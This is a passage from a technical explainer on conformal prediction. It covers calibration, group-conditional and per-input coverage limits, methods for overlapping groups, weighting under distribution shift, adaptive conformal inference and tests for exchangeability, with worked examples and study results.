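18.1, 18.9, 19.6, 20.1, 20.6, 21.0, 21.5, 22.2 and 23.1.

The nine ages divide the number line into ten gaps, each with a probability of 1/10. All the ages are above 18, so the distribution gives a chance of at least 90% that the person is over 18. For a limit of 20, three ages are below and six above, so the chance is between 60% and 70%. This ten-point uncertainty comes from the gap that contains the limit, and random tie-breaking picks a value in that range. With 999 calibration cases, the uncertainty would be only a tenth of a percentage point. The distribution also provides intervals at any level. For example, 18.1 to 23.1 is an 80% interval because it contains eight of the ten gaps.

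If the data are exchangeable, the true answer falls in each tenth of its distribution one time in ten. Like coverage, this holds on average over all cases, so the 90% may be far off for some groups. The age-estimation model tended to overestimate the ages of younger people, so a 17-year-old is more likely to get an estimate well above 18 than you would expect from the average.

### A comparison with uncalibrated intervals

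A neural network can also learn to output the two ends of an interval without any conformal step, as in the QD-Soft method. Its loss function favours narrow intervals and adds a penalty when too few training answers fall inside them. Bellotti and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Lei and Bellotti that compared QD-Soft with a conformal method, DOICR, on two data sets.

DOICR also trains the network to give narrow intervals. According to Messoudi and colleagues, it repeatedly splits the training data at random, computes a conformal threshold on one part and reduces the average interval width on the other. After training, it computes the final threshold on a separate calibration set, which QD-Soft doesn't have. Because the training depends on α, every new confidence level needs a new network.

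On the first data set, coverage was slightly below the confidence level for both methods, but DOICR came closer, especially at high levels. On the second, which consisted of X-rays for estimating bone age, DOICR's coverage matched the confidence level well, while QD-Soft's was far too high at some levels and far too low at others. Bellotti and Zhao report only coverage, not interval width. Widths would be hard to compare anyway, because intervals that cover too little can be arbitrarily narrow.

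### Guarantees for a whole patient

Models often predict many values at once. In radiotherapy planning, a network predicts the radiation dose at every voxel, or small cube, of a patient's body. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) studied this problem in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, using data on 340 people with head-and-neck cancer.

Each patient can contribute only one calibration score, even though the calibration data contain millions of voxels. Voxels from the same patient tend to have similar errors, so they are not exchangeable with those of a new patient. Only the patients are exchangeable. Brodeur and colleagues tried two ways of computing the score. The first takes the largest error anywhere in the patient's body. At α = 0.1, the intervals then contain the true dose at *every* voxel for at least 90% of patients. The second takes the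 90th percentile of the patient's errors, which guarantees that the intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels for at least 90% of patients.

The predictions were averaged over 16 networks and had a mean error of 2.5 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. Brodeur and colleagues split 100 further patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated this 25 times. On average, each guarantee held for 89% to 91% of test patients. The table gives median interval widths in Gy, on a scale from 0 to 80.

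| Guarantee | Threshold | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voxels | One for the whole body | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| All voxels | One per region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| 90% of voxels | One for the whole body | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% of voxels | One per region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| 90% of voxels | One per region, scaled errors | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

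Requiring the intervals to cover every voxel makes them so wide that they are almost useless. A single badly predicted voxel determines the patient's score, and the threshold based on these scores applies everywhere. The intervals are 56 Gy wide, which is 70% of the scale, even though the typical error is only a few gray. Allowing one voxel in ten to fall outside its interval reduces the widths by more than half, but those voxels could all lie in one important organ. Separate thresholds for each region limit this risk and also narrow the intervals for the tumour, where the predictions are more accurate. The 90% guarantee applies to each region separately, so all three regions might be correct for as few as 70% of patients.

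The last row divides each error by the disagreement among the 16 networks. This helped most in the rest of the body, which is the most varied region, but it usually made the intervals worse when combined with the all-voxel guarantee. One voxel where the networks predict nearly the same wrong dose is enough to produce a huge score. When the all-voxel guarantee used a single threshold for the body, the typical interval for organs at risk covered the full 80 Gy.

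Some of the intervals' width arises because doctors can choose between several acceptable treatment plans for the same patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe a patient for whom the doctor can spare one of the two parotid (salivary) glands only by giving the other a high dose. The distribution of each gland's dose then has two separate peaks, so its intervals have to stretch from low to high. Taken together, the intervals also allow a high dose to both glands, which no doctor would accept. Even a set with two pieces for each voxel would not solve this, because it would still allow any combination of the pieces. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that future methods should account for the dependence between doses at different voxels and provide guarantees for clinically important properties of the plan.

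## Error rates within groups and for individual cases

Suppose a conformal predictor has 97.5% coverage for a group that makes up 80% of cases and 60% coverage for everyone else. Its marginal coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. This meets the guarantee for α = 0.1, but the prediction sets miss the true answer in 40% of cases in the smaller group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's 95% intervals for the effect of a blood-pressure drug could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

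Conditional coverage can refer to several rates. Coverage by group is the rate among cases whose inputs share a feature, such as patients under 25. Coverage by true label is the rate among cases with a certain answer, such as patients who have disease A. Coverage at an exact input, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), is the rate among cases with identical inputs. A predictor with 95% coverage at every exact input also has 95% coverage in every group defined by the inputs, but not necessarily for every label. If 95% of patients have disease B whatever their symptoms, a predictor that always gives {B} has 95% coverage at every input and 0% coverage for patients with disease A.

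### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Without further assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees coverage at every exact input can't give useful sets. Tibshirani and colleagues derive this from a 1955 theorem on hypothesis tests. Suppose there are K labels and a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, whatever distribution the cases come from. At any possible input whose exact value has probability zero, such as a precise combination of weight, temperature and blood values, the method's set then contains at least (1 − α)K labels on average. A method that ignores the data achieves the same coverage and this minimum average size by giving all K labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

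The proof compares two worlds. In the real one, patients with the measurements x₀ might all have disease B. The other is identical except that patients with exactly these measurements are equally likely to have any of the K diseases. No past patient has exactly these measurements, so the past data and the new patient's input look the same in both worlds, and the method produces the same sets.

The guarantee must also hold in the altered world, where the true disease at x₀ is picked at random from the list. To contain that disease with probability at least 1 − α, a set must include, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of the list. The sets must be just as large in the real world, even if any doctor would recognise disease B immediately.

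For regression, the answer at x₀ in the altered world is drawn at random from an interval of length L. The prediction set must then have an average length of at least (1 − α)L. Since L can be any length, the average is infinite. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a version in 2014. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, when the inputs are continuous, the set at almost every input has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, so the infinite average doesn't just come from a few enormous intervals among many short ones.

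A natural compromise is to ask for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. If errors are normally distributed, a 99.5% interval is about 43% wider than a 95% one. For subgroups of 1%, the overall level rises to 99.95%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration cases.

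This is difficult because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups, but the list must be simple relative to the amount of data. For example, it might contain every group of patients within some distance of a central point. If there are more than twice as many features as past cases, a guarantee for all these groups under every exchangeable distribution again requires intervals about as wide as the crude method's.

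### Assumptions that make it possible

The proof fails if the same inputs recur. For example, two yes-or-no symptoms give only four possible inputs, and past data will normally include many patients with each. Changing the answers at one input would then show up in the data, so the user can treat each input as its own group.

Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can also make coverage at every input possible. The textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the answers lie around a straight line with normal errors of constant variance. The prediction error divided by its estimated standard error then follows the same t-distribution at every input. The model rules out a sudden change at a single input, so the interval doesn't have to allow for one. The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong.

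A weaker assumption is that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. Cases near x₀ are then informative about x₀, and coverage at each input can approach the target as the data grow. Smoothness does not guarantee coverage at each input for any particular sample size, but the improvement can be large in practice. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) simulated data whose noise varied smoothly with a single input. They estimated that coverage differed from the target by an average of 7.6 percentage points with constant-width intervals and 1.5 points with conformalized quantile regression.

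### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest way to guarantee coverage by group is to calibrate each group separately. The user divides the calibration set into groups that don't overlap, such as age bands, and finds a threshold for each from that group's scores alone. A new case gets the threshold of its own group. The cases within a group are exchangeable, so the usual proof applies and coverage is at least 1 − α in every group.

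The same method can guarantee coverage for each true label. To test whether a new patient has disease A, the user compares the patient's score for A only with the scores of calibration patients who had A. The Parkinson's study used this method to set a separate cutoff for each diagnosis.

Vovk and colleagues introduced the general method in 2003 and called it Mondrian conformal prediction. The name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

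Separate thresholds require a lot of data. The minimum of 19 calibration cases at α = 0.05 applies to each group, and coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. At α = 0.1, dividing 1,000 calibration cases into ten groups of 100 raises the standard deviation of coverage from about 1 percentage point to about 3 in each group.

This problem is worse because groups cannot overlap. A woman over seventy is both a woman and a person over seventy, so the user has to create a separate group for each combination of sex and age. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, many of which may contain hardly anyone. Barber and colleagues avoid combinations by finding a threshold for each overlapping group and giving each case the highest threshold among its groups. This keeps the guarantee for every group but makes many sets larger than necessary.

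### Overlapping groups and weightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a more precise method. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f. Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and f(X) is a weight for each case. If f is 1 for everyone, the equation describes marginal coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it describes coverage among women. The equation can't hold for every f without useless sets, so the user chooses a limited class of weightings.

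For a list of overlapping groups, the method gives each group a number and adds up the numbers of the groups that a case belongs to. The total is the case's threshold. For example, the numbers might be 10 for everyone, 4 for people over seventy and −2 for women, so a woman over seventy would have a threshold of 12. To test a candidate answer, the method

1. adds the new case to the calibration set, with the score it would have if the candidate were true;
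2. fits the group numbers to all n + 1 scores by quantile regression, using the pinball loss;
3. keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the new case's fitted threshold.

In step 2, raising the number for women by a small amount increases the loss by α times that amount for each woman whose score is below her threshold and reduces it by (1 − α) times that amount for each woman whose score is above. At the best fit these changes cancel, so a share α of women have scores above their thresholds. The same is true of every other group on the list. With the true answer filled in, the new case is exchangeable with the others, so its score exceeds its threshold with probability α in each group.

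This argument ignores scores that exactly equal their thresholds. Taking them into account, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage in a group G is at least 1 − α. For continuous scores it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

With ten groups, 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage is at most about 95% in a group that makes up 20% of the population. For a group that makes up 5%, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit coverage. A randomised version of the method has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group. The guarantee applies only to groups the user lists. If the list includes women and people over seventy, the guarantee doesn't apply to women over seventy unless the user lists them as a separate group.

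Fitting a new regression for every candidate would be slow. But if the method rejects one score, it also rejects all higher ones, so it only has to find the highest acceptable score.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration and a coverage target of 90%. They wanted the target to hold when communities are weighted by their share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Over 200 random splits of the data, split conformal prediction reached 90% only in the unweighted average, while the new method also reached it under all four weightings. The new method also improved coverage in communities where a racial group's share was among the highest, although these communities had not been specified as separate groups.

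The method can also use a much broader class of weightings, such as those that focus on communities similar to a given one. Exact coverage is then impossible, but the fit can be used to estimate how far coverage will be from the target. In the crime data, estimated coverage was below 90% for communities with older residents and above 90% for those with high incomes.

These guarantees may make prediction sets larger. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

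### Fitting the thresholds only once

A faster alternative fits the quantile regression once, on the calibration set alone. Christopher Jung and colleagues proposed this for overlapping groups in 2023. The method loses the exact guarantee because it no longer treats the new case like the calibration cases.

Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, the published version of *A Few Observations*, gives a nearly complete answer. Write d for the number of groups and m for the expected number of calibration cases in one of them. With high probability over the calibration set, the error rate in every group exceeds α by at most a constant times

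√(α d log n / m) + d log n / m.

When m is large, the square-root term dominates, so four times as much data roughly halves the excess. The earlier analysis by Jung and colleagues had a fourth root, which would require about sixteen times as much data for the same reduction. A lower bound from 2024 shows that no method based on thresholds of this kind can improve on the square-root rate by more than a logarithmic factor. However, the constant is unspecified, so a hospital can't use the formula to calculate how many patients it needs.

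Duchi compared this one-time fit with Gibbs and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100 pictures. The groups were the top and bottom fifths of the pictures along ten random directions in the network's internal features. With a single threshold for all pictures, coverage varied substantially between groups. Both adaptive methods kept coverage near the 90% target. Overall, coverage was slightly below the target with the one-time fit and slightly above it with Gibbs and colleagues' method. The one-time fit was roughly 8,000 times faster.

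The shortfall is larger when there are many groups for the amount of data. In a simulation, it was clearest with fewer than about ten calibration cases per group number. Duchi reduced it by fitting the thresholds at a stricter level,

(α − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n).

For example, with ten group numbers, 200 calibration cases and a target error rate of 10%, the user would fit at about 7.9%. This worked well in the simulation, but there is no proof that it works well in general.

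Kandinsky conformal prediction also fits the thresholds once, but lets groups depend on the label as well as the input, so a group can consist of, say, toxic comments that mention religion. Its threshold q(x, y) can differ between candidate answers for the same case. Groups may overlap, unlike in the Mondrian method, and a case can be a partial member of a group. For instance, if a data set doesn't record race, a person with an estimated 70% probability of belonging to a racial group counts as 0.7 of a member.

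Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the error in weighted coverage shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), without Duchi's logarithmic factor. The bound on the error within a group is the bound on this weighted error divided by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups.

In one experiment, Bairaktari and colleagues predicted personal income in 31 US states without giving the predictor each test case's state. They used 4,000 calibration cases per state. On average across the states, the Kandinsky method's coverage was closer to the target than that of ordinary split conformal prediction or the highest-threshold method. However, one of its two versions produced larger sets as the number of states increased.

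A second experiment, on detecting toxic comments, used 16 overlapping groups defined by each comment's label and the people it mentioned. Separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments worked best with an average of 250 calibration comments per group, but Kandinsky did better when the average was above about 500. A user with little data may therefore be better off with a few broad groups.

### Testing coverage by group

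To test coverage by group, the user needs labelled cases not used for training or calibration. The basic test is to count how many prediction sets in each group contain the true answer. Small groups give noisy results. If the true coverage is 90%, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points with 50 test cases and 1.1 points with 750.

*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) sorts test cases into ten clusters of about 750 similar inputs each and reports the difference between the highest and lowest cluster coverage. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every cluster, this difference would average about 3 percentage points.

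A more common measure, the coverage gap, is the average distance between each group's coverage and the target. It can miss a problem if the groups are badly chosen. Another test searches for the worst slab, the slice of the input space between two parallel planes where coverage is lowest. This test can produce false alarms, because a search through many slices will find some with low coverage by chance.

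Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set contains the true answer. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 90%. A classifier that beats it on cases outside its training data shows that coverage varies, and the size of its advantage estimates how much.

They compared the tests on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. Constant-width intervals had the right marginal coverage, but their coverage at individual inputs was off by 9.8 points on average. Ideal intervals had 90% coverage at every input. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

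| Test | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap between clusters and target | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74% | 79% |
| Average deviation, estimated by classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The coverage gap was nearly the same for the two, because the clusters depended on all eight inputs and mixed easy cases with hard ones. The slab test wrongly indicated a serious problem with the ideal intervals. Only the classifier's estimate was roughly right for both. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can't exceed the true deviation, but a weak classifier may miss a real problem.

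An average deviation also counts coverage that is too high the same way as coverage that is too low. In the example at the start of this section, it is 12 points, half from each group. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) therefore separately reports the share of cases with coverage below the target and their average shortfall. Here these would be 20% and 30 points, which is much more informative for someone in the smaller group.

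### Equal coverage and unequal sets

Raising coverage in a group usually means giving it larger sets. Suppose the predictor from the start of this section estimates bone age, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 months in the larger group and 16 months in the smaller one. A single margin of about 13.4 months on each side gives 97.5% coverage in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. Separate thresholds give 90% coverage in both, but they widen the smaller group's margin to 26.3 months while narrowing the larger group's to 9.9 months.

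The average margin hardly changes, at 13.2 months, but the smaller group's intervals are now almost three times as wide as the larger group's. They reflect the model's errors more accurately, but a doctor may find them too wide to act on, and the difference in width can affect decisions about members of each group. Narrowing the smaller group's intervals without losing coverage requires a better model for that group. More training data may help if the group was poorly represented, but not if bone age varies more among its members.

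In a benchmark of 12 regression data sets, Braun and colleagues found that methods designed for conditional coverage came closest to achieving it. Better conditional coverage often meant larger prediction sets overall.

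## What happens when new data differ from the calibration data

Shafer and Vovk ran a 95% conformal predictor online on the 9,298 handwritten digits in the US postal data, once in random order and once in the original order. In random order, about 5% of the prediction sets missed the correct digit. In the original order, the error rate was 5% on the first 7,291 images and 8% on the last 2,007. Researchers usually train on the first group and test on the second. The two groups differ systematically, so the original order is not exchangeable.

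The table shows what happened on the last 2,007 images of each run.

| | Random order | Original order |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, right | 1,905 | 1,838 |
| One digit, wrong | 21 | 27 |
| Empty | 81 | 142 |

Nearly all the extra errors were empty sets. A user could have noticed the problem without knowing any true digits, because 7% of the sets were empty instead of 4%. The single-digit sets were still right 99% of the time. Shafer and Vovk say that it depends on the circumstances whether an error rate of 8% is acceptable instead of the promised 5%.

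### Why coverage changes

The coverage proof requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. This condition fails when the new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration cases. If new cases tend to score higher, the threshold is too low and coverage falls.

Coverage can change even if the model works as well as before on every type of case. The predictor at the start of the last section had 97.5% coverage in a group that made up 80% of cases and 60% coverage in the rest, which averages 90%. If the two groups become equally common, coverage drops to 78.75%. If the smaller group disappears, coverage rises to 97.5% and the sets are larger than necessary.

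Separate thresholds for the two groups would keep coverage at 90% or more for any mix of them. Similarly, a coverage guarantee at every exact input would still hold after any change in the mix of inputs, but in most problems it is impossible to give one with useful sets. A guarantee for each true label would still hold after any change in the mix of labels, but it requires many examples of each label. Correcting for one particular change is easier.

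### Weighted p-values

Suppose 20% of past patients were over seventy, but half of the new ones are. A new patient is then 2.5 times as likely as a past one to be over seventy (0.5/0.2) and 0.625 times as likely to be younger (0.5/0.8). Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use such ratios as weights. Covariate shift means that the inputs have changed but the distribution of answers for any given input has not. If w(x) is the weight of input x, the p-value of a candidate answer becomes

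p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration cases with scores at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary p-value. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so patients over seventy can have a weight of 4 and younger ones a weight of 1.

For example, suppose that two of the nine calibration patients from earlier, those with the highest scores (0.62 and 0.85), were over seventy. The new patient's nonconformity scores are again 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90 for diseases A, B and C.

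| Disease | Ordinary p-value | Weighted, younger patient | Weighted, patient over seventy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 9/16 = 0.56 | 12/19 = 0.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 5/16 = 0.31 | 8/19 = 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 1/16 = 0.06 | 4/19 = 0.21 |

At α = 0.2 the ordinary set is {A}. The weighted set is {A, B} for a younger patient and {A, B, C} for an older one. The weighted sets are larger because older patients, who tended to have high scores, are now more common.

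The proof needs only one change. Given the ten patients without their order, the probability that a particular patient is the new one is proportional to that patient's weight, instead of 1/10. The weighted p-value uses these probabilities, so coverage is again at least 1 − α.

The method requires the answers for a given input to follow the same distribution as before, so it doesn't help if a disease starts to cause different symptoms. Every type of new input must also occur in the population that supplied the calibration data, because otherwise the ratio is infinite. Finally, the user must know the ratio or estimate it well.

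Estimating the ratio requires a large collection of new inputs, but not their answers. The user trains a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability r of being new, the input's weight is r/(1 − r). Other methods don't use a classifier. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones on average. *KMM-CP* (2026) applies this method to conformal prediction.

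Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a coverage target of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test cases with a known formula. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Under the shift, weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated by logistic regression or a random forest raised it to 91.0%. The test was favourable because there were few inputs and logistic regression could represent the ratio exactly.

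Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the nine patients, the effective number of cases is 15²/39, or about 6. In the wing experiment, the variation in coverage closely matched that of an unweighted method using the effective number of cases for that experiment. Estimated weights can also be extreme. In about 2% of cases the random forest gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

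A user who is unsure of the weights can compute the threshold for each plausible choice of weights and use the highest. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this preserves the guarantee if the true weights are among those considered. However, considering all possible weights would guarantee coverage at every individual input, so the prediction sets would usually be useless.

A similar method handles label shift, in which the labels become more or less common but the inputs for each label look the same. For example, a disease may become more common during an epidemic without any change in its symptoms. The weights then depend on the label. Since the new patient's label is unknown, the method tests each possible label using that label's weight. If both the inputs and their relation to the answers change, the user needs a weight for every combination of input and answer, and these weights can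 rarely be estimated.

### Fixed weights for recent data

Often the user expects the data to drift but doesn't know how. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues choose the weights before seeing the data. The new case has a weight of 1, the most recent past case a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, where ρ is slightly below 1. The p-value formula is the same as before.

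Their guarantee holds for any data but includes a penalty:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ).

Here wᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data sequence and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

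If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the distribution of the data, so every dᵢ is zero and there is no penalty. However, Barber and colleagues point out that the 2019 weighted method for covariate shift has no coverage guarantee if there was no shift.

The bound is easiest to interpret for independent cases. If the distribution moves by at most ε at each step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 2 percentage points when ε = 0.0001 and 20 points when ε = 0.001, which is too large to be useful. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

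A smaller ρ discounts old data faster but leaves less data to work with. With ρ = 0.99, the weights of all past cases add up to less than 99, however long the record is. The lowest possible p-value is therefore above 1/100, so a 99% prediction set always contains every possible answer. The same is true of a 90% prediction set with ρ = 0.9.

Barber and colleagues simulated sequences of 2,000 cases in which the linear relation between the inputs and the answer stayed constant, changed suddenly twice or drifted steadily. The table shows average coverage and interval width for full conformal prediction at 90% confidence, with ρ = 0.99 for the weighted versions.

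| Method | No change | Two sudden changes | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0%, width 3.31 | 83.5%, width 5.99 | 83.8%, width 3.73 |
| Weighted scores | 90.7%, width 3.39 | 88.4%, width 6.83 | 88.8%, width 4.29 |
| Weighted scores and model | 90.7%, width 3.42 | 90.6%, width 4.13 | 90.7%, width 3.45 |

Weighting the scores restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. The last version also gave recent cases more weight when fitting the regression, which improved the predictions and made the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't allow such a model, because the model depends on the order of the data, but Barber and colleagues add a randomisation step that makes it possible to use one. They also tested the methods on data on electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90%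 for a long stretch while that of the weighted method stayed close to the target.

The bound with equal weights applies to ordinary conformal prediction, which helps explain why it often works on data that are not quite exchangeable. A sharper version of the bound compares only the scores, so drift in inputs that the model ignores does no harm.

The user can't calculate the penalty, because the distances are unknown. It is also uncertain whether coverage will rise or fall, since it falls if the answers become more variable and rises if they become less variable. Choosing weights from the data is harder to justify. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) chooses weights this way for data that arrive over time, and notes that nobody can compute the distances in the corresponding bound from a single stream.

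### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true answers arrive soon after the predictions, the user can correct the error rate directly. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level αₜ that changes after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ).

The error is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when one set in ten is wrong.

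If the working level starts at 0.1, three misses in a row lower it to −0.035. At a negative level, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss. At least seven such sets follow before the level returns to zero. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the prediction is certain to miss and the level falls. The working level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

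This limit is enough to prove the guarantee. Each error above the target rate pushes the level down, and each error below it pushes the level up, so a large surplus or deficit of errors would take the level out of its range. After T predictions, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 this is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the result holds even if an opponent chooses each answer or the user's own decisions alter later cases.

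This guarantee applies to the long-run average and is much weaker than guaranteed coverage for the next case. Nine sets that contain every possible outcome followed by an empty set also have 90% coverage. With γ = 0.05, a long run of hits can raise the working level close to 1, and the formula then allows up to 31 misses in the next 100 predictions.

With a large step size γ, the method reacts quickly but the sets swing between too large and too small. With a small γ, it takes longer to correct an error. For γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound after 1,000 predictions is 18 percentage points.

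The swings continue even when the data are stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a closely related method that adjusts the score threshold directly. With a constant step size and independent draws from one distribution, the probability of covering the next answer repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Shrinking the steps over time prevents this if the scoring rule stabilises, but it also makes the method slower to react to a later change.

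Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They refitted a standard volatility model to the last 1,250 trading days and aimed for 90% coverage. With a fixed α, coverage over two-year windows was at times far from 90% for some stocks. The fixed-α intervals for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks. Gibbs and Candès looked most closely at four stocks, which they picked because a fixed α clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing.

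Stock prices suit this method because the true answer is available the next day. A hospital that predicts five-year survival would have to wait five years for the first correction, and its patient population could change several times before then.

Later work tries to improve coverage over shorter periods. The 2021 paper had such a result, but it required the user to know the size of the shift, to assume a particular type of random process (a hidden Markov model) and never to refit the regression model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), by the same two authors, drops all three conditions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors as new data arrive, so that the sets adjust sooner. Its long-run guarantee is the same as before, because the guarantee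 depends only on the sequence of hits and misses, so experiments are needed to show that a method is faster or more accurate.

### Testing for a change

The user can also monitor the data and stop relying on the predictor when exchangeability fails. In online prediction, the user can test for this with the p-values of the true answers. If the data are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many small p-values in a short time suggest that the data are no longer exchangeable.

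One way to combine them is to imagine a gambler who bets on small p-values, starting with a capital of 1. After each p-value p, the capital is multiplied by

(1 − λp) / (1 − λ/2),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.9, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.74, one of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 multiplies it by 0.18. If the data are exchangeable, the bet doesn't make money on average. By a 1939 result known as Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of being false, even if the test runs forever. From a capital of 1, nine p-values of 0.05 in a row are enough to set it off.

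This simple bet is slow to react to a change that follows a run of exchangeable cases. It breaks even on average only because of rare large wins, so after 100 such cases the capital has usually fallen below a thousandth of its starting value and must recover before the alarm can sound. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the bet only as an illustration and refer to more powerful designs.

The score determines which changes the test can detect. If the score is the answer itself, small p-values come from unusually high answers, so the test detects an upward trend. If the score is the model's prediction error, the test detects worsening predictions. If the score uses only the inputs, the test can run without the true answers, but it can't detect a change in how the answers depend on the inputs, and it may raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect coverage.

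The p-values are independent only if each case is added to the data before the next prediction. With a fixed calibration set, all the p-values depend on the same scores, so the argument above does not apply.

Bellotti and Zhao suggest rebuilding the model when the test raises an alarm. For example, a model trained on old CT scans may work badly on images from newer scanners. They also propose running the test after weighting the data, to check whether the weights have removed the difference. A lack of alarms is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the change may be too small or too recent to detect.

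### Labels that never occurred in calibration

None of the weights above can correct for a label that is missing from the calibration data, because the ratio of its new frequency to its old one is infinite. If the classifier can't output that label either, every prediction set for a case with that label will omit it. For example, if 5% of new cases have such a label and coverage is 90% among the others, overall coverage is 85.5%.

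For example, a pathology classifier trained on certain cancer subtypes may receive a slide that shows none of them. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRUECAM, a conformal framework for models that identify subtypes of this cancer from scans of whole tissue slides. It is designed to address both the models' limits and differences between the data in development and in use. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) describes the framework as model-agnostic, meaning that it isn't tied to one classifier.

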